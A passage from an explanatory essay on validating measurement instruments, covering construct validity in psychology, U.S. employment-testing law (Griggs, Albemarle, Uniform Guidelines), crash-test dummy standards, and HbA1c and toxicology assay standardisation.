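The two measures of diligence correlate 0.50. This is convergent validity, meaning that different methods of measuring the same trait give similar results. A test also needs discriminant validity, meaning that it doesn't correlate too highly with measures of other traits. The 0.50 should exceed the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method, and it is well above both of them (0.15 and 0.10). It should preferably also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. It is higher than the 0.40 for the questionnaire but lower than the 0.55 for supervisors, who seem to rate diligent people as patient too. Campbell and Fiske added that the traits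 should show the same pattern of correlations whatever the method, which takes at least three traits to check.

The two measures of patience agree much less, with a correlation of only 0.20. Low reliability can't explain this, because correcting for it raises the correlation only to 0.27. The company has two fairly reliable measures of patience that mostly measure different things.

Real results were often no better. In a 1934 study, classmates' ratings of children's courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74 with each other, but their ratings of courtesy correlated only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The sense-of-humour section of the George Washington Social Intelligence Test correlated 0.48 with an ordinary comprehension test but only about 0.3 with the test's own sections on remembering faces and recognising moods, so there was little sign of a separate social intelligence for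 the test to measure. In an assessment of clinical psychologists that Campbell and Fiske considered typical of the best personality ratings available, self-ratings correlated only 0.31 to 0.46 with teammates' ratings, even for the traits on which they agreed most.

### Objections to construct validity

Some psychologists wanted to keep validating tests against definite criteria. Anne Anastasi had written in 1950 that claiming a test measures anything beyond its criterion was "pure speculation". The worry is that construct validity may be too loose to refute anything. A prediction may fail because the test is bad, the theory is wrong or the experiment was badly designed, and someone who has spent years on the test can always blame the theory.

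Cronbach and Meehl accepted that a single failure doesn't show which part is wrong. But they said that an author who changes the theory must test the new version on fresh data, and that nobody can keep claiming validity after repeated failures. They also held that a practitioner is not justified in basing final decisions on a test's scores until there is evidence that the test is valid. They therefore refused to accept the Rorschach as a whole, despite its successes, because enough of its predictions had failed.

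The psychopathic deviate scale of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, was a harder case for Cronbach and Meehl. High scores turned up among hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors and people who later dropped out of high school. Cronbach and Meehl took this variety as support for the scale, since any clinician who knew the questionnaire would have guessed the results. A sceptic could answer that a trait shared by careless hunters and actors might fit almost anyone. The results are much stronger evidence if clinicians predict them before seeing the data.

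Few researchers have been so strict in practice. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that psychologists adopted the term "construct validity" but seldom did the validation work, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. The charge of looseness is therefore fair to much of psychology, but less fair to the theory, especially after Campbell and Fiske, whose table sets out comparisons that a test can clearly fail.

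Joel Michell, an Australian psychologist, has questioned an assumption that both sides shared, that traits such as intelligence are quantities. Length is a quantity because lengths add up, which can be checked by laying two rods end to end, but nobody can combine two people's anxieties this way. A questionnaire might rank people correctly even if the step from a score of 20 to 30 represents a much larger difference in anxiety than the step from 30 to 40. Michell argues that psychologists assumed these traits were quantities when they should have tested that hypothesis.

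One reply is that researchers can test whether an attribute is a quantity without physically adding anything. The theory of conjoint measurement, which R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey published in 1964, uses the joint effect of two factors on an outcome, such as how a person's ability and a question's difficulty affect the chance of a right answer. If the results follow certain patterns of order, both factors behave like quantities. One such pattern is that a person who is more likely than another to solve the easy questions is also more likely to solve the hard ones. Random errors make these patterns difficult to check in real data, and psychologists have seldom tried.

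The more practical reply is that many uses of a test don't require it to measure a quantity. An employer with a pass mark needs to know only that people above it tend to do the job better than people below it. Early thermometers were useful in the same way before anyone could justify treating their degrees as equal. Michell's objection therefore matters most for claims about how much more anxious or intelligent one person is than another, and for statistics that assume every point on the scale is the same size.

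### From the score to its use

Cronbach and Meehl had remarked that one validates a principle for making inferences, not a test. Samuel Messick, who worked at the Educational Testing Service, an American test publisher, built a theory on this in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). He held that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and to the actions people take because of it. An arithmetic test might support a decision about which class a pupil should join, but not a decision to dismiss the pupil's teacher.

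Messick described two main threats to a test's validity. A test may leave out part of the construct, as when a driving test includes no driving at night. It may also measure things irrelevant to the construct. For example, difficult prose in a science exam lowers the scores of poor readers who know the science, and a familiar passage in a reading test raises the scores of the pupils who know it. Both faults are common enough outside psychological testing that researchers now audit AI benchmarks for them.

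Messick also counted the social consequences of testing as evidence about validity, but he did not think an unwelcome result by itself made a test invalid. If a group scores badly on a science test because the questions are written in difficult prose, the test is faulty. But if the scores are low because the group's schools taught less science, they may be accurate, and what to do about them is a question of social policy.

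### Rules and court rulings

The APA published its committee's *Technical Recommendations* in 1954, with the agreement of two other associations. The *Recommendations* asked publishers to report separately on each type of inference for which they recommended a test. Some requirements were marked "essential" and others only "very desirable". Explaining the theory behind a test was only "very desirable", because it went beyond what most test authors did at the time. The APA and two educational associations later replaced the *Recommendations* with joint standards, now called the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which they have revised several times. The 1999 edition adopted Messick's unified view of validity. Unlike the ASTM standard for impact tests, which specifies the machine and the bar, the *Standards* specify what evidence a test needs and leave its design to the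 author.

American courts began to demand such evidence because of racial discrimination. Duke Power, an electricity company, had openly restricted Black workers at a North Carolina plant to the Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other departments. On 2 July 1965, the day the employment provisions of the Civil Rights Act took effect, the company began requiring new employees in those other departments to pass two aptitude tests in addition to having a high school diploma. One was the Wonderlic, a short test of general intelligence, and the other covered mechanical comprehension. The company set the pass marks near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of graduates would have failed. In a separate case, 58% of white candidates but only 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included these two.

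Duke Power had not studied whether its tests predicted job performance. A vice president testified that the company had thought they would generally improve the workforce, and its lawyers pointed out that the Act allowed "professionally developed" ability tests. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this defense. White employees hired before the diploma requirement were doing well without a diploma. The Court wrote that any test "must measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". Under the ruling, a test that excludes Black applicants at a higher rate is unlawful, whatever the employer's intent, unless the employer can show that it is related to the job.

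Albemarle, a paper company, tried to meet this requirement only four months before its own trial. It hired an industrial psychologist, who spent half a day at the mill and designed a study for the mill's officials to run. The officials compared the test scores of 105 employees in ten groups of jobs with supervisors' rankings of the same employees. Scores on at least one of the Wonderlic's two supposedly interchangeable forms correlated significantly with the rankings in seven groups. Scores on a second intelligence test correlated significantly in three groups, and the combination that applicants had to pass did so in only two.

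In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court rejected the study for four reasons:

1. The results were patchy, and nobody had analysed what skills the jobs needed, so the company couldn't extend a good result from one job to another.
2. The supervisors had ranked people on who "did a better job", without any agreement about what that meant.
3. Most of the jobs were near the top of their departments, but the company used the tests to select beginners.
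4. The study covered experienced workers, all but four of them white, whereas the applicants were younger, less experienced and often not white.

The Court also noted that the company's own officials had run the study just before the trial, and said judges should examine such work with great care. Some employees in these senior jobs had scored as low as 8 on the Wonderlic, while applicants needed 18.

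Psychologists will recognise most of these defects. The second is Cronbach and Meehl's point that a criterion may be no more valid than the test. The Court had less reason to take the patchy results as a sign that the jobs really differed. The groups averaged about ten people, and with ten people a correlation of this kind has to reach roughly 0.6 to be statistically significant. A true correlation of 0.6, weakened to 0.38 by unreliable tests and rankings, would usually go undetected. So the results might have been patchy even if every job had needed the same skills. This didn't help Albemarle, because the company had to prove the tests were related to the jobs.

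Validation was expensive, and Justice Harry Blackmun worried that strict rules would push employers towards racial quotas instead. A year later, the U.S. Supreme Court was less demanding. In *Washington v. Davis*, it let the police in Washington, D.C. keep a verbal test that predicted recruits' results in training school, without evidence that it predicted how well they did the job.

### What an employer has to show

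In 1978 four federal agencies turned these principles into instructions by adopting the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under a rule of thumb in the Guidelines, a test has an adverse impact if one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. If 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants pass, the ratio is 0.75, and the employer must justify the test.

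The employer usually starts with a job analysis, which identifies the important parts of the work. It then needs data showing that scores correlate with performance on those parts, according to *Notes on Albemarle Paper v. Moody and Washington v. Davis*. The pass mark must fit the normal proficiency of the workforce. To use the same study for a second job, the employer must show that the two jobs don't differ significantly. The Guidelines also accept content validity, so a company can test typists by having them type. They accept construct validity too, but with a warning that its use in employment was still new and required more extensive evidence. Even if the employer proves its case, applicants can win by showing that another test would serve the company equally well and exclude fewer of them.

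The burden of proof has moved back and forth since then. The Supreme Court shifted more of it to plaintiffs in 1989, and Congress wrote the *Griggs* rule into law in 1991, according to EBSCO. In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop enforcing rules against unintended discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the Act, then told its staff to close most pending cases of that kind, according to Mondaq's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact*. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that treats aptitude tests as job-related unless the plaintiff proves otherwise, which is nearly the reverse of *Griggs*.

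On 16 October 2026 the EEOC sent a final rule for White House review that would withdraw its guidelines on validating tests, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). The agency planned for the rule to take effect in January 2027. Rejected applicants could still sue under the Civil Rights Act. Employers would lose the legal protection they get from validating a test as the guidelines describe, as National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) points out.

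## Crash-test dummies, 1966 to the present: a court rejects an unready instrument

In *Griggs* and *Albemarle*, employers lost because they hadn't shown that their tests had much to do with the jobs. In 1972, between those two rulings, a federal appeals court rejected a crash test because of a more basic problem with its dummy. Two laboratories could follow the instructions for building the dummy, end up with different ones, and get different results from the same car.

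### The airbag rule and its dummy

Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, when it expected more than 50,000 Americans to die on the roads that year. The Act provided for federal safety rules, which it called standards. Each had to be practicable, meet the need for safety and "be stated in objective terms".

In 1970 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) decided to require passive restraints, which protect people without any action on their part. In practice this meant airbags. Seat belts worked well, but only 20 to 30% of people wore a lap belt, and at most 5% also wore a shoulder belt. By August 1975 every new car would have to pass head-on, angled, side and rollover tests without relying on anyone to buckle up.

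Whether a car passed the crash tests depended on readings from sensors in a dummy. The dummy's chest could not decelerate at more than 60 g, apart from very brief peaks, and an index calculated from the head's deceleration could not exceed 1,000. A manufacturer faced a fine of $1,000 for each car that broke the rule, up to $400,000, and a court could stop its sales. The agency told manufacturers to use a dummy that met J963, a recommended practice that the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) had published in 1968.

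Chrysler, Ford and other manufacturers sued. In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the Sixth Circuit found that J963 did not specify at least three parts of the dummy tightly enough. It set no adequate limits on how far the neck could bend, so a builder could make it very stiff or very loose, which changed the forces on the head. It included a test of how far the chest gives way under a load, but laboratories could run the test in different ways, and two dummies that passed could record very different chest decelerations in a crash. It required the head to have a human shape, a cavity for instruments and a pliable covering, but did not specify the covering's thickness or its response to a blow.

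The engineers already knew all this. In May 1971 SAE's subcommittee on dummies had noted that J963 "was intended to specify a research tool" and could serve only as a guide. The agency had also warned, when it first proposed the dummy, that results might not be fully reproducible.

The court set three requirements for an "objective" test. It must be able to give identical results when someone exactly duplicates the conditions. It must show decisively, through a rational procedure, whether a car complies. And it must base that finding on instrument readings, not people's opinions. The judges took this definition from the Center for Auto Safety, which had criticised the dummy in its comments to the agency but supported the rule in court.

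### New airbags, but not new dummies

The manufacturers had also argued that the agency could require only technology that already existed. The court disagreed, because Congress had wanted to push the industry to invent. But the court held that manufacturers could not be made to develop a new restraint and, at the same time, the device that would measure it. An engineer who changes an airbag and sees the chest reading fall needs to know that the airbag caused the improvement, and with J963 the cause might have been a different dummy.

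The agency's notices had described the J963 dummy as the best available, which may have been true, although General Motors had suggested improvements to the specification. But being the best available did not help a manufacturer whose car passed with one J963 dummy and failed with another. In court the agency relied on a promise to issue better specifications later, which would have left companies designing restraints for a dummy they had not seen.

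The agency also promised to disregard a failure in its own test if the manufacturer's tests were sound and showed a pass, and only a difference between dummies explained the failure. The court called this assurance illusory, because officials would have to judge whether the manufacturer had tested properly and whether the dummies explained the different results. A company could also have exploited the promise by picking the most forgiving dummy that J963 allowed and then blaming any later failure on the agency's stiffer one.

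Judge William Miller disagreed with this part of the ruling. He read the Act as separating a safety rule from the methods of checking compliance, and thought that only the rule had to be objective. In his view, a limit of 60 g was objective because it was measurable. The agency could supply a complete dummy specification later, as long as it did so a reasonable time before the rule took effect, and could make the industry help develop it. Miller feared that the majority had indefinitely postponed a device that would save lives.

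He was right that delay had a downside. But a 60 g limit on a dummy's chest has no fixed meaning until someone specifies how the chest is built, just as the energy needed to break a steel bar depends on the pendulum. Since Miller accepted that manufacturers needed the full specification before the deadline, the practical disagreement was partly about how much time they should get to work with it.

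The court struck out only the paragraph that required the J963 dummy. It ordered the agency to write specifications that would give comparable results in different laboratories, and to delay the passive-restraint requirement until a reasonable time after that. The manufacturers had also complained that the dummy poorly predicted what happens to people, but the court did not rule on that complaint. In this case, "objective" therefore covered the consistency of the readings but not their validity.

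### How a dummy gets into the law

In 1973 the agency created Part 572 of the Code of Federal Regulations to hold the specifications of its dummies. The first entry was the Hybrid II, which represented an average man. *The Process of Evaluation and Documentation of Crash Test Dummies*, by Rhule, Rhule and Donnelly, describes the procedure the agency developed for later candidates. Cheaper checks come first, because a fault found late can force engineers to change the dummy and repeat earlier tests.

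The agency's staff first take several dummies apart and compare every piece with the engineering drawings, which must be free of patents and other restrictions. For a dummy of a ten-year-old child, two manufacturers each designed one half, exchanged drawings, and built the half the other had designed. The agency bought a complete dummy from each, then assembled a third from the two original halves. The first two were within 1% of the specified total weight.

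Certification tests come next. A laboratory drops the dummy's head, bends its neck or strikes its chest under controlled conditions. Laboratories usually repeat these tests just before and after a crash test to show that the dummy was working properly. To set the limits for the lower leg of Thor, a newer family of dummies, the agency obtained legs from several manufacturers and put each through every test three times. It then averaged the important responses, such as peak force, and set the limits at 10% below and above each average.

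Research on human legs guided the choice of these tests, but the limits came from measurements of the dummy legs, much as NIST uses its own machines to assign values to its steel bars. Passing therefore shows only that a leg behaves like other Thor legs. The agency needs separate evidence that Thor legs behave like human legs.

A dummy must also be durable enough to give accurate readings in a crash test that the car fails. To test this, engineers hit the dummy harder than they expect it to be hit in a crash, then inspect it for damage.

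To check whether a dummy gives repeatable results and whether dummies of the same design agree with each other (reproducibility), testers divide the standard deviation of the results by their average. The agency rates a result of up to 5% as excellent and anything above 10% as unacceptable. When it dropped the heads of two side-impact dummies five times each, the results varied by 1.1% for one head, 1.6% for the other, and 5.4% for the two together. Most of the combined variation therefore came from the difference between the two heads, each of which was very consistent.

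Rhule and colleagues warn that good repeatability figures can mislead. If a dummy's ribs can move only 50 mm, violent blows will push them to their stops and produce a reading of 50 mm every time, which looks like perfect repeatability.

The remaining requirement is biofidelity, or likeness to the human body. Researchers strike cadavers and dummies in the same way and compare the responses. The agency judged the match by eye until recently, when it adopted a numerical ranking that researchers had published in 2002. Even so, a side-impact dummy called the ES-2 went through extensive crash tests in several vehicles before anyone noticed that its back plate was carrying force in a way no human back would.

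The agency still follows the court's definition of objectivity. *NHTSA's THOR-05F Development Update* (Hutter, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2026) gives "Ensure objectivity in ATD response" as the purpose of consistency tests on a new small female dummy (an ATD, or anthropomorphic test device, is a dummy). The team ran 570 tests on three dummies in four laboratories, and no measurement varied by more than 10%. The limits are again 10% either side of the average.

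That margin is tight for some measurements. Compression of the lower chest averaged 42.7 mm with a standard deviation of 3.6 mm, so the limits are only about 1.2 standard deviations from the average. If the results are normally distributed, roughly a quarter of those from similar dummies would fall outside the limits. For the peak force on the upper chest, which varied by 4.5%, about one in 40 would fall outside.

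Detailed drawings alone don't keep an instrument constant. In 2019 NHTSA reported that existing chest jackets for its older small female dummy did not meet the specification in Part 572. It adopted a revised specification in *Anthropomorphic Test Devices; HIII 5th Percentile Female Test Dummy; Incorporation by Reference* (2025).

### Crash ratings and deaths on the road

A consistent dummy in a standard crash could still give results that bear little relation to real accidents. Much of the American evidence on how well crash tests reflect real accidents comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. Since 1995 it has run its own tests, separate from the government's, and rated cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

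The most informative comparison uses head-on crashes between two vehicles of the same type, one rated good and the other poor in the institute's first frontal test. Because both drivers are in the same crash, many other differences are removed. *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026) reports that, in a 2005 study by Farmer, the odds of dying were 74% lower for the driver of the good vehicle (95% confidence interval 28% to 91%). The rating was a better guide when the crash resembled the test. When Farmer included all crashes between such pairs, the estimate fell to 34% and the interval included no effect.

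A later frontal test, in which only a quarter of the car's width hits the barrier, showed a smaller benefit. In IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones. In one study cited in *Relationship between Vehicle Safety Ratings and Drivers' Injury Severity*, European ratings separated cars by the risk of severe or fatal injury but not by the risk of minor injury.

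Schumacher and colleagues estimate that the institute's tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. They calculated how much lower the death rate was in good-rated cars, then worked out how many more people would have died if the share of such cars had never risen. In side crashes, the death rate for people wearing seat belts was 47% lower in good-rated cars. The claim that the tests saved lives is believable, but the total is much less certain. The death rates are mostly unadjusted for who was driving or how heavy the car was, and the total includes lives saved by improvements that manufacturers might have made anyway. The institute was also assessing its own programme.

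*Factors associated with mortality in rear-seated adult passengers* found no benefit from a good side rating for adults in the back seat. When another vehicle struck their side, 57.9% of those in good-rated cars died, compared with 55.0% in poor-rated cars. This is weak evidence against the ratings, because only 172 of the 621 passengers were in rated cars. The study also covered only accidents in which somebody died, so it left out crashes in which a good-rated car saved everyone.

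A rating also stops being useful for comparing cars once they all do well. According to IIHS (2026), few models performed well when the institute introduced each test, but virtually every new model was rated good by the time the institute updated or dropped it. Manufacturers may also improve only what a test covers, so in 2017 the institute added a passenger-side version of the quarter-width test to make sure they strengthened both sides of the car.

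### Women and the average man

The early dummies represented an average-sized man, and engineers scaled that design down for a small woman and up for a large man, as NHTSA's *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026) explains. NHTSA's *Anthropomorphic Test Dummy; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) added the small female dummy to Part 572, 27 years after the Hybrid II. Critics say this history has left women less well protected.

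Women suffer more injuries in comparable crashes. In *Sex-Based Differences in Odds of Motor Vehicle Crash Injury Outcomes*, Craig, Atwood and colleagues (2026) built 150 statistical models for different injuries and types of crash, adjusting for up to 23 other factors such as age, height and crash severity. Women had significantly higher odds of injury in 39 models, and men in none. If there were no difference between the sexes, chance would produce about four such results in each direction, although the models overlap and are therefore not independent. In frontal crashes, women's odds of a moderate or worse injury were 46% higher. Records for about 68% of the people lacked at least one relevant detail, and the researchers filled these gaps by imputation.

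The evidence on deaths is less clear. Craig and colleagues found no significant difference. Other NHTSA research put women's risk of dying 18.3% above men's in vehicles from model years 1960 to 2009, but 6.3% above in those from 2010 to 2020. For 2015 to 2020 models, NHTSA puts the gap at 2.9%. Abrams and Bass (2024), in *Female vs. male relative fatality risk in fatal motor vehicle crashes*, found a gap of about 12% among 25-year-olds in passenger cars, but they counted crashes from 2010 to 2020, many of which must have involved older cars.

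Some of the difference comes from what people drive. More than 20% of the men in one set of crashes were in pickups, compared with less than 5% of the women, according to Claims Journal's *Study: Smaller Cars May Be Why Crashes Injure Women More* (2021). Vehicle choice can't explain all of the difference, because Craig and colleagues adjusted for the vehicles' relative weights in their models of frontal crashes.

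Women's higher injury rates don't prove that the dummies are to blame, since women's bodies might be more vulnerable in any car. Whiplash research offers more direct evidence. In *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests*, Linder, Kullgren and Svensson (2026) tested two car seats, from a Saab and an Audi, that had protected women and men differently in real accidents. They tested each seat at 16 km/h with an average-sized dummy of each sex. The two dummies moved differently enough that an engineer could not have predicted the female dummy's results from the male dummy's. Two seats are a small sample, but this is the relevant comparison because regulators and rating programmes use the average male dummy to represent the average adult.

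The agency's new small female dummy, the THOR-05F, uses data from women's bodies and scores much better for biofidelity than the scaled-down one. Engineers began building prototypes in 2015, and a test in the back seat bent the ribs of the 2018 version and broke its sensors. By January 2026 the dummy had passed its tests of consistency and durability, but the agency was still working out which readings should count as dangerous. Requiring a proven instrument has a drawback here too, because the older dummy remains the legal one during this long development.

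Even the new dummy represents only a very small woman, 151 cm tall and weighing 49 kg. According to EcoloAuto's *Techno décryptée — THOR-05F*, Astrid Linder, who led the whiplash study, does not think it represents the female population. Her team has built a dummy based on the average woman. In 2026 the American agency was still gathering data to decide whether it needed a dummy of that size.

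## Blood tests and chemical safety tests, 1980s to the present: validation planned in advance

In 1993, a large trial linked the results of one blood test in people with diabetes to damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves. Most hospitals ran other versions of the test, so their doctors could not compare results with the trial's. Crash-test engineers can face the opposite problem, having a dummy that gives consistent readings for years before they know which readings mean that a person would be hurt. Toxicologists, who study whether chemicals are harmful, have tried to avoid such problems by deciding in advance what a new test must show before regulators accept it.

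### A blood test without a common scale

Glucose in the blood gradually sticks to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, and more of it sticks when the glucose level is higher. HbA1c is haemoglobin with glucose attached at one particular position. Red cells circulate for about 106 days, but a blood sample contains cells of all ages, so an HbA1c result mostly reflects the previous 30 to 60 days, as English and Lenters-Westra explain in *HbA1c method performance*. An ordinary glucose test shows the level only at the time of the blood draw.

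In the 1980s laboratories measured HbA1c with many different assays (laboratory procedures for measuring a substance) and had no reference material to check them against. Some assays counted all the haemoglobin with sugar attached, and others counted only part of it. According to English and Lenters-Westra, the standard deviation between laboratories was more than 20% of the average result. For blood with an average result of 8%, that is more than 1.6 percentage points, so two laboratories could differ by more than 4 points without either making a mistake.

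### The trial of 1993

The Diabetes Control and Complications Trial tested whether keeping blood glucose close to normal prevents the long-term complications of type 1 diabetes. *The effect of intensive treatment of diabetes on the development and progression* (1993) reports that researchers randomly assigned 1,441 patients to conventional or intensive treatment. Conventional treatment was one or two insulin injections a day. Patients on intensive treatment used an insulin pump or took at least three injections a day, and adjusted their doses based on frequent glucose measurements. About half of the patients had no retinopathy (damage to the retina) at the start, and the rest had a mild form. The researchers followed them for an average of 6.5 years.

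| Complication | Reduction with intensive treatment | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| New retinopathy | 76% | 62% to 85% |
| Worsening of mild retinopathy | 54% | 39% to 66% |
| Some protein in the urine, an early sign of kidney damage | 39% | 21% to 52% |
| More protein in the urine | 54% | 19% to 74% |
| Nerve damage | 60% | 38% to 74% |

The benefits were so clear that the trial ended a year early, according to *Blood Glucose Control Studies for Type 1 Diabetes*, a page from NIDDK, the American institute that funded it. The main drawback was that severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar) became two to three times as common.

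The median HbA1c was about 7% with intensive treatment and 9% with conventional treatment. Risk also rose steadily with HbA1c across the whole range. *Measurement of HbA1c in multicentre diabetes trials* (Arch, Blair and colleagues, 2016) cites the trial's finding that retinopathy progressed 25% more slowly at an HbA1c of 9% than at 10%. These results are strong evidence of predictive validity, but they don't prove that every drug that lowers HbA1c will prevent complications, because the researchers randomised the treatment, not the HbA1c level.

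The researchers had kept their own measurements consistent. Before replacing their first assay, Bio-Rex 70, with a faster automated one, they worked out how the two sets of results compared. They then kept running some samples on both assays for the rest of the trial, without telling the laboratories which ones. But a patient who got a result of 8% from a local hospital couldn't tell whether it corresponded to 7% or 9% in the trial. Results from two hospitals could differ by more than the results of the two treatments did.

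### Copying the trial's assay

In April 1993 the American Association for Clinical Chemistry set up a subcommittee to solve this problem. The ideal solution would have been a pure sample of HbA1c and a method known to measure it correctly, but neither existed. The subcommittee therefore recommended the trial's own assay as an interim reference, according to NGSP's *Background*, a history by the programme that resulted. The assay was still in use because researchers were still following the trial's patients. If a laboratory's results matched it, doctors could read their patients' risks directly from the trial, whether or not the assay was the most accurate one available.

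Sending every laboratory the same calibration sample aligned some of the other assays but not all, because preserving blood can change how an assay responds to it. The subcommittee decided that manufacturers should adjust their own assays, using whatever material suited each one, and then prove on fresh blood that the results matched.

The National Glycohemoglobin Standardization Program (NGSP) began doing this in 1996. To be certified, a manufacturer must measure 40 samples and get at least 36 results within 5% of the reference, according to a talk published by QuidelOrtho, a maker of diagnostic tests. Also in 1996, the College of American Pathologists began sending laboratories fresh blood to see whether the programme was working in practice. Since 2007 the College has graded the laboratories against the programme's values, according to NGSP. The American Diabetes Association had already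 begun recommending HbA1c targets in 1994, when many laboratories still couldn't reliably tell whether a patient had met them.

### A better reference and an awkward number

The trial's assay separated types of haemoglobin by electric charge, so its HbA1c readings included some other substances. In the mid-1990s the International Federation of Clinical Chemistry (IFCC) formed a working group to find a proper reference. The group defined HbA1c exactly in chemical terms, produced nearly pure HbA1c and nearly pure haemoglobin without glucose, and mixed the two in known proportions. In 2002 it published a reference method calibrated with these mixtures. The mixtures provided an independent check that Regnault lacked for his thermometers and NIST lacks for its pendulums.

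The new method gave much lower results. NGSP's *IFCC Standardization of HbA1c* gives the equation that links the two scales, with both values as percentages:

trial value = 0.9148 × IFCC value + 2.152

A patient at 7% on the trial's scale is at only 5.3% on the more accurate one. The old values were still good for predicting complications, because their error was regular enough to describe with an equation. But reporting the lower percentages would have been risky. Patients who knew to aim for 7% might have relaxed when they saw 6% on the new scale, which is about 7.6% on the trial's scale.

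In 2007 the IFCC recommended changing the units to millimoles of HbA1c per mole of haemoglobin. The patient at 7% now has a result of 53 mmol/mol, which people are unlikely to mistake for a percentage. Major manufacturers now calibrate their instruments to the IFCC method and use the equation to calculate the old percentages. Doctors still rely on the trial to interpret the results, although its assay no longer defines the scale.

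Japan did not adopt the new units. In 2014 it replaced its national scale, which read 0.4 points lower than the American one, with the American percentages so that doctors could compare results internationally. English and Lenters-Westra call this a step back scientifically, but it was a reasonable choice for doctors, who mostly need their results to be on the same scale as the research they rely on.

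### From monitoring to diagnosis

In 2011 the World Health Organization accepted an HbA1c of 6.5% (48 mmol/mol) as a criterion for diagnosing diabetes, provided that laboratories used standardised assays and strict quality checks. The 1993 trial alone could not justify this use, because everyone in it already had diabetes. One advantage of HbA1c is that it varies little within one person. *Impact of analytical and biological variations on classification of diabetes* puts this natural variation at 1.8%, compared with 5.7% for fasting glucose and 16.7% for the oral glucose tolerance test, which measures glucose after a sugary drink.

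A few years later, 17 organisers sent samples from the same two pools of blood to 2,166 laboratories, nearly all in Europe, as the EurA1c Trial Group reports in *EurA1c*. Among the 1,517 laboratories that received fresh blood, the average result was only 0.2 mmol/mol too high, and the standard deviation between laboratories was 4.4% of the average. In the old units the same standard deviation is 3.0%, because the conversion equation adds 2.15 to every result, which raises the average without adding spread. Such percentages can therefore be compared only when they are in the same units. American surveys give about 3.5% in the old units. In China the figure fell from 7.3% in 2008 to 3.1% in 2021, while the number of participating laboratories grew tenfold, according to Bao and Zhu (2022), in *Clinical application guidelines for blood glucose monitoring in China (2022 edition)*.

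About 95% of the laboratories in EurA1c met the IFCC's criterion, an error of less than 5 mmol/mol for a sample near 50. This is a big improvement on the 1980s, but errors of this size still matter near a threshold. With a standard deviation of 4.4%, a person whose true value is 46 mmol/mol has roughly a one in six chance of getting a result above 48 mmol/mol from a randomly chosen laboratory.

The averages also hide some groups that did badly. In Austria, 11 laboratories using the same manufacturer's assay agreed closely with each other (standard deviation 2.6%), but their results averaged 5.8 mmol/mol too low, an error they couldn't have discovered by comparing results among themselves.

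Small devices in clinics can give less consistent results. In a British trial in children, clinics mostly used portable devices, and a central laboratory tested the same blood. Arch and colleagues compared 590 pairs of these measurements. Neither set of results was higher on average, but one local result in five differed from the central one by more than 10%, the limit the researchers had set in advance. Even after two decades of standardisation, they recommended that trials with several centres use a central laboratory.

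### Patients for whom HbA1c misleads

The assay can give wrong results for people with sickle-cell trait, who carry one copy of the gene for an unusual haemoglobin. This haemoglobin can interfere with assays that separate haemoglobin by charge. Roberts, a pathologist in Mississippi, estimated in 1998 that 6 to 9% of African Americans have the trait. The College of American Pathologists (2019) included blood with sickle-cell trait in one of its surveys. On the sample with the worst results, 87.1% of laboratories came within 6% of the target, but only 60% of those using one particular assay did. A laboratory can avoid most of these errors by choosing an assay that the variant doesn't affect.

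In other patients the assay correctly measures HbA1c, but HbA1c no longer reflects their average glucose. Red cells that live longer than usual collect more glucose. Bao and Zhu write that iron deficiency can raise HbA1c for this reason, while chronic liver disease can lower it by shortening the cells' lives. They advise doctors to use only glucose measurements to diagnose diabetes in patients who are pregnant, are on dialysis, have sickle-cell disease, or have recently lost blood or had a transfusion. Better agreement between laboratories can't help these patients, because the problem is construct validity.

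Despite these exceptions, HbA1c is much better standardised than many other blood tests. Lorde, Elgharably and Kalaria (2023), in *Impact of Variation between Assays and Reference Intervals*, cite a study in which different instruments measured the hormone oestradiol in the same sample and gave results from 9.4 to 64.8 picograms per millilitre. The correct value was 14.1. European advice treats a value below 14 as a sign of early ovarian failure in some women, so their diagnosis could depend on which instrument the hospital uses.

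### Validation as a planned process

Toxicologists cannot run a trial like the one in diabetes, because they may not randomly assign people to a chemical that might cause cancer. They have mostly tested chemicals on animals instead. Since the 1960s they have also developed alternatives that use fewer animals or none, such as tests on cultured cells and laboratory-grown skin. A regulator who receives results from an alternative test has to decide whether to trust them as much as results from the animal test.

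In the 1990s each research group decided for itself how to validate a new method. *History of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) test guidelines* (Kojima, 2025) describes two large Japanese studies of tests for eye irritation. One involved more than 50 institutions, but its data sheets were incomplete and the statistical analysis took over a year. The other was planned meticulously but had no independent review afterwards, and the health ministry did not accept the results. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes guidelines for testing chemicals. Many methods from this period never reached it or failed during its review.

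Experts agreed on common principles for validation at an OECD workshop in 1996, and in 2005 the OECD published them in detail as Guidance Document 34. It defines validation as establishing the reliability and relevance of a method for a specific purpose. Kandárová and Letašiová (2011) explain in *Alternative methods in toxicology* that reliability covers repeatability and reproducibility, and that results must also stay consistent over time. Relevance covers how well the test measures or predicts the effect of interest in the target species, and whether this is useful for the purpose.

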